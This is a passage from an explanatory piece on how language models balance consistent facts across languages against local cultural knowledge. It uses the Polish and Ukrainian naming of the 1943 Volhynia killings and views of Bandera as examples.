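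The researchers found that the two kinds of knowledge are easiest to separate by depth. A model's middle layers do more to transfer facts between languages, while its deeper layers, nearer the output, do more to make answers local. Developers can use this difference to improve the balance between the two, but the researchers couldn't remove the trade-off completely. They conclude that some loss of cultural nuance comes with alignment itself.

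That work concerns cultural knowledge in general and did not test answers about rulers. If the result carries over, a developer who pushed a model to give the same facts about Bandera in Polish and Ukrainian might also weaken its knowledge of how each nation remembers him, which it would need to attribute verdicts correctly. Developers should therefore check both that the facts match across languages and that the model can still describe each side's view in terms that side would accept.

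Some local knowledge can't be separated from a verdict. Poles usually call the killings of 1943 the Volhynia slaughter, and Ukrainians usually call them the Volhynia tragedy. The Polish name implies a perpetrator, while the Ukrainian one could also describe a natural disaster. A model that used only the familiar name in each language would sound natural to both readers, but it would take the Polish side in Polish and the Ukrainian side in Ukrainian. Giving both names and explaining who uses which adds only a few words, and each reader learns that the other name exists.
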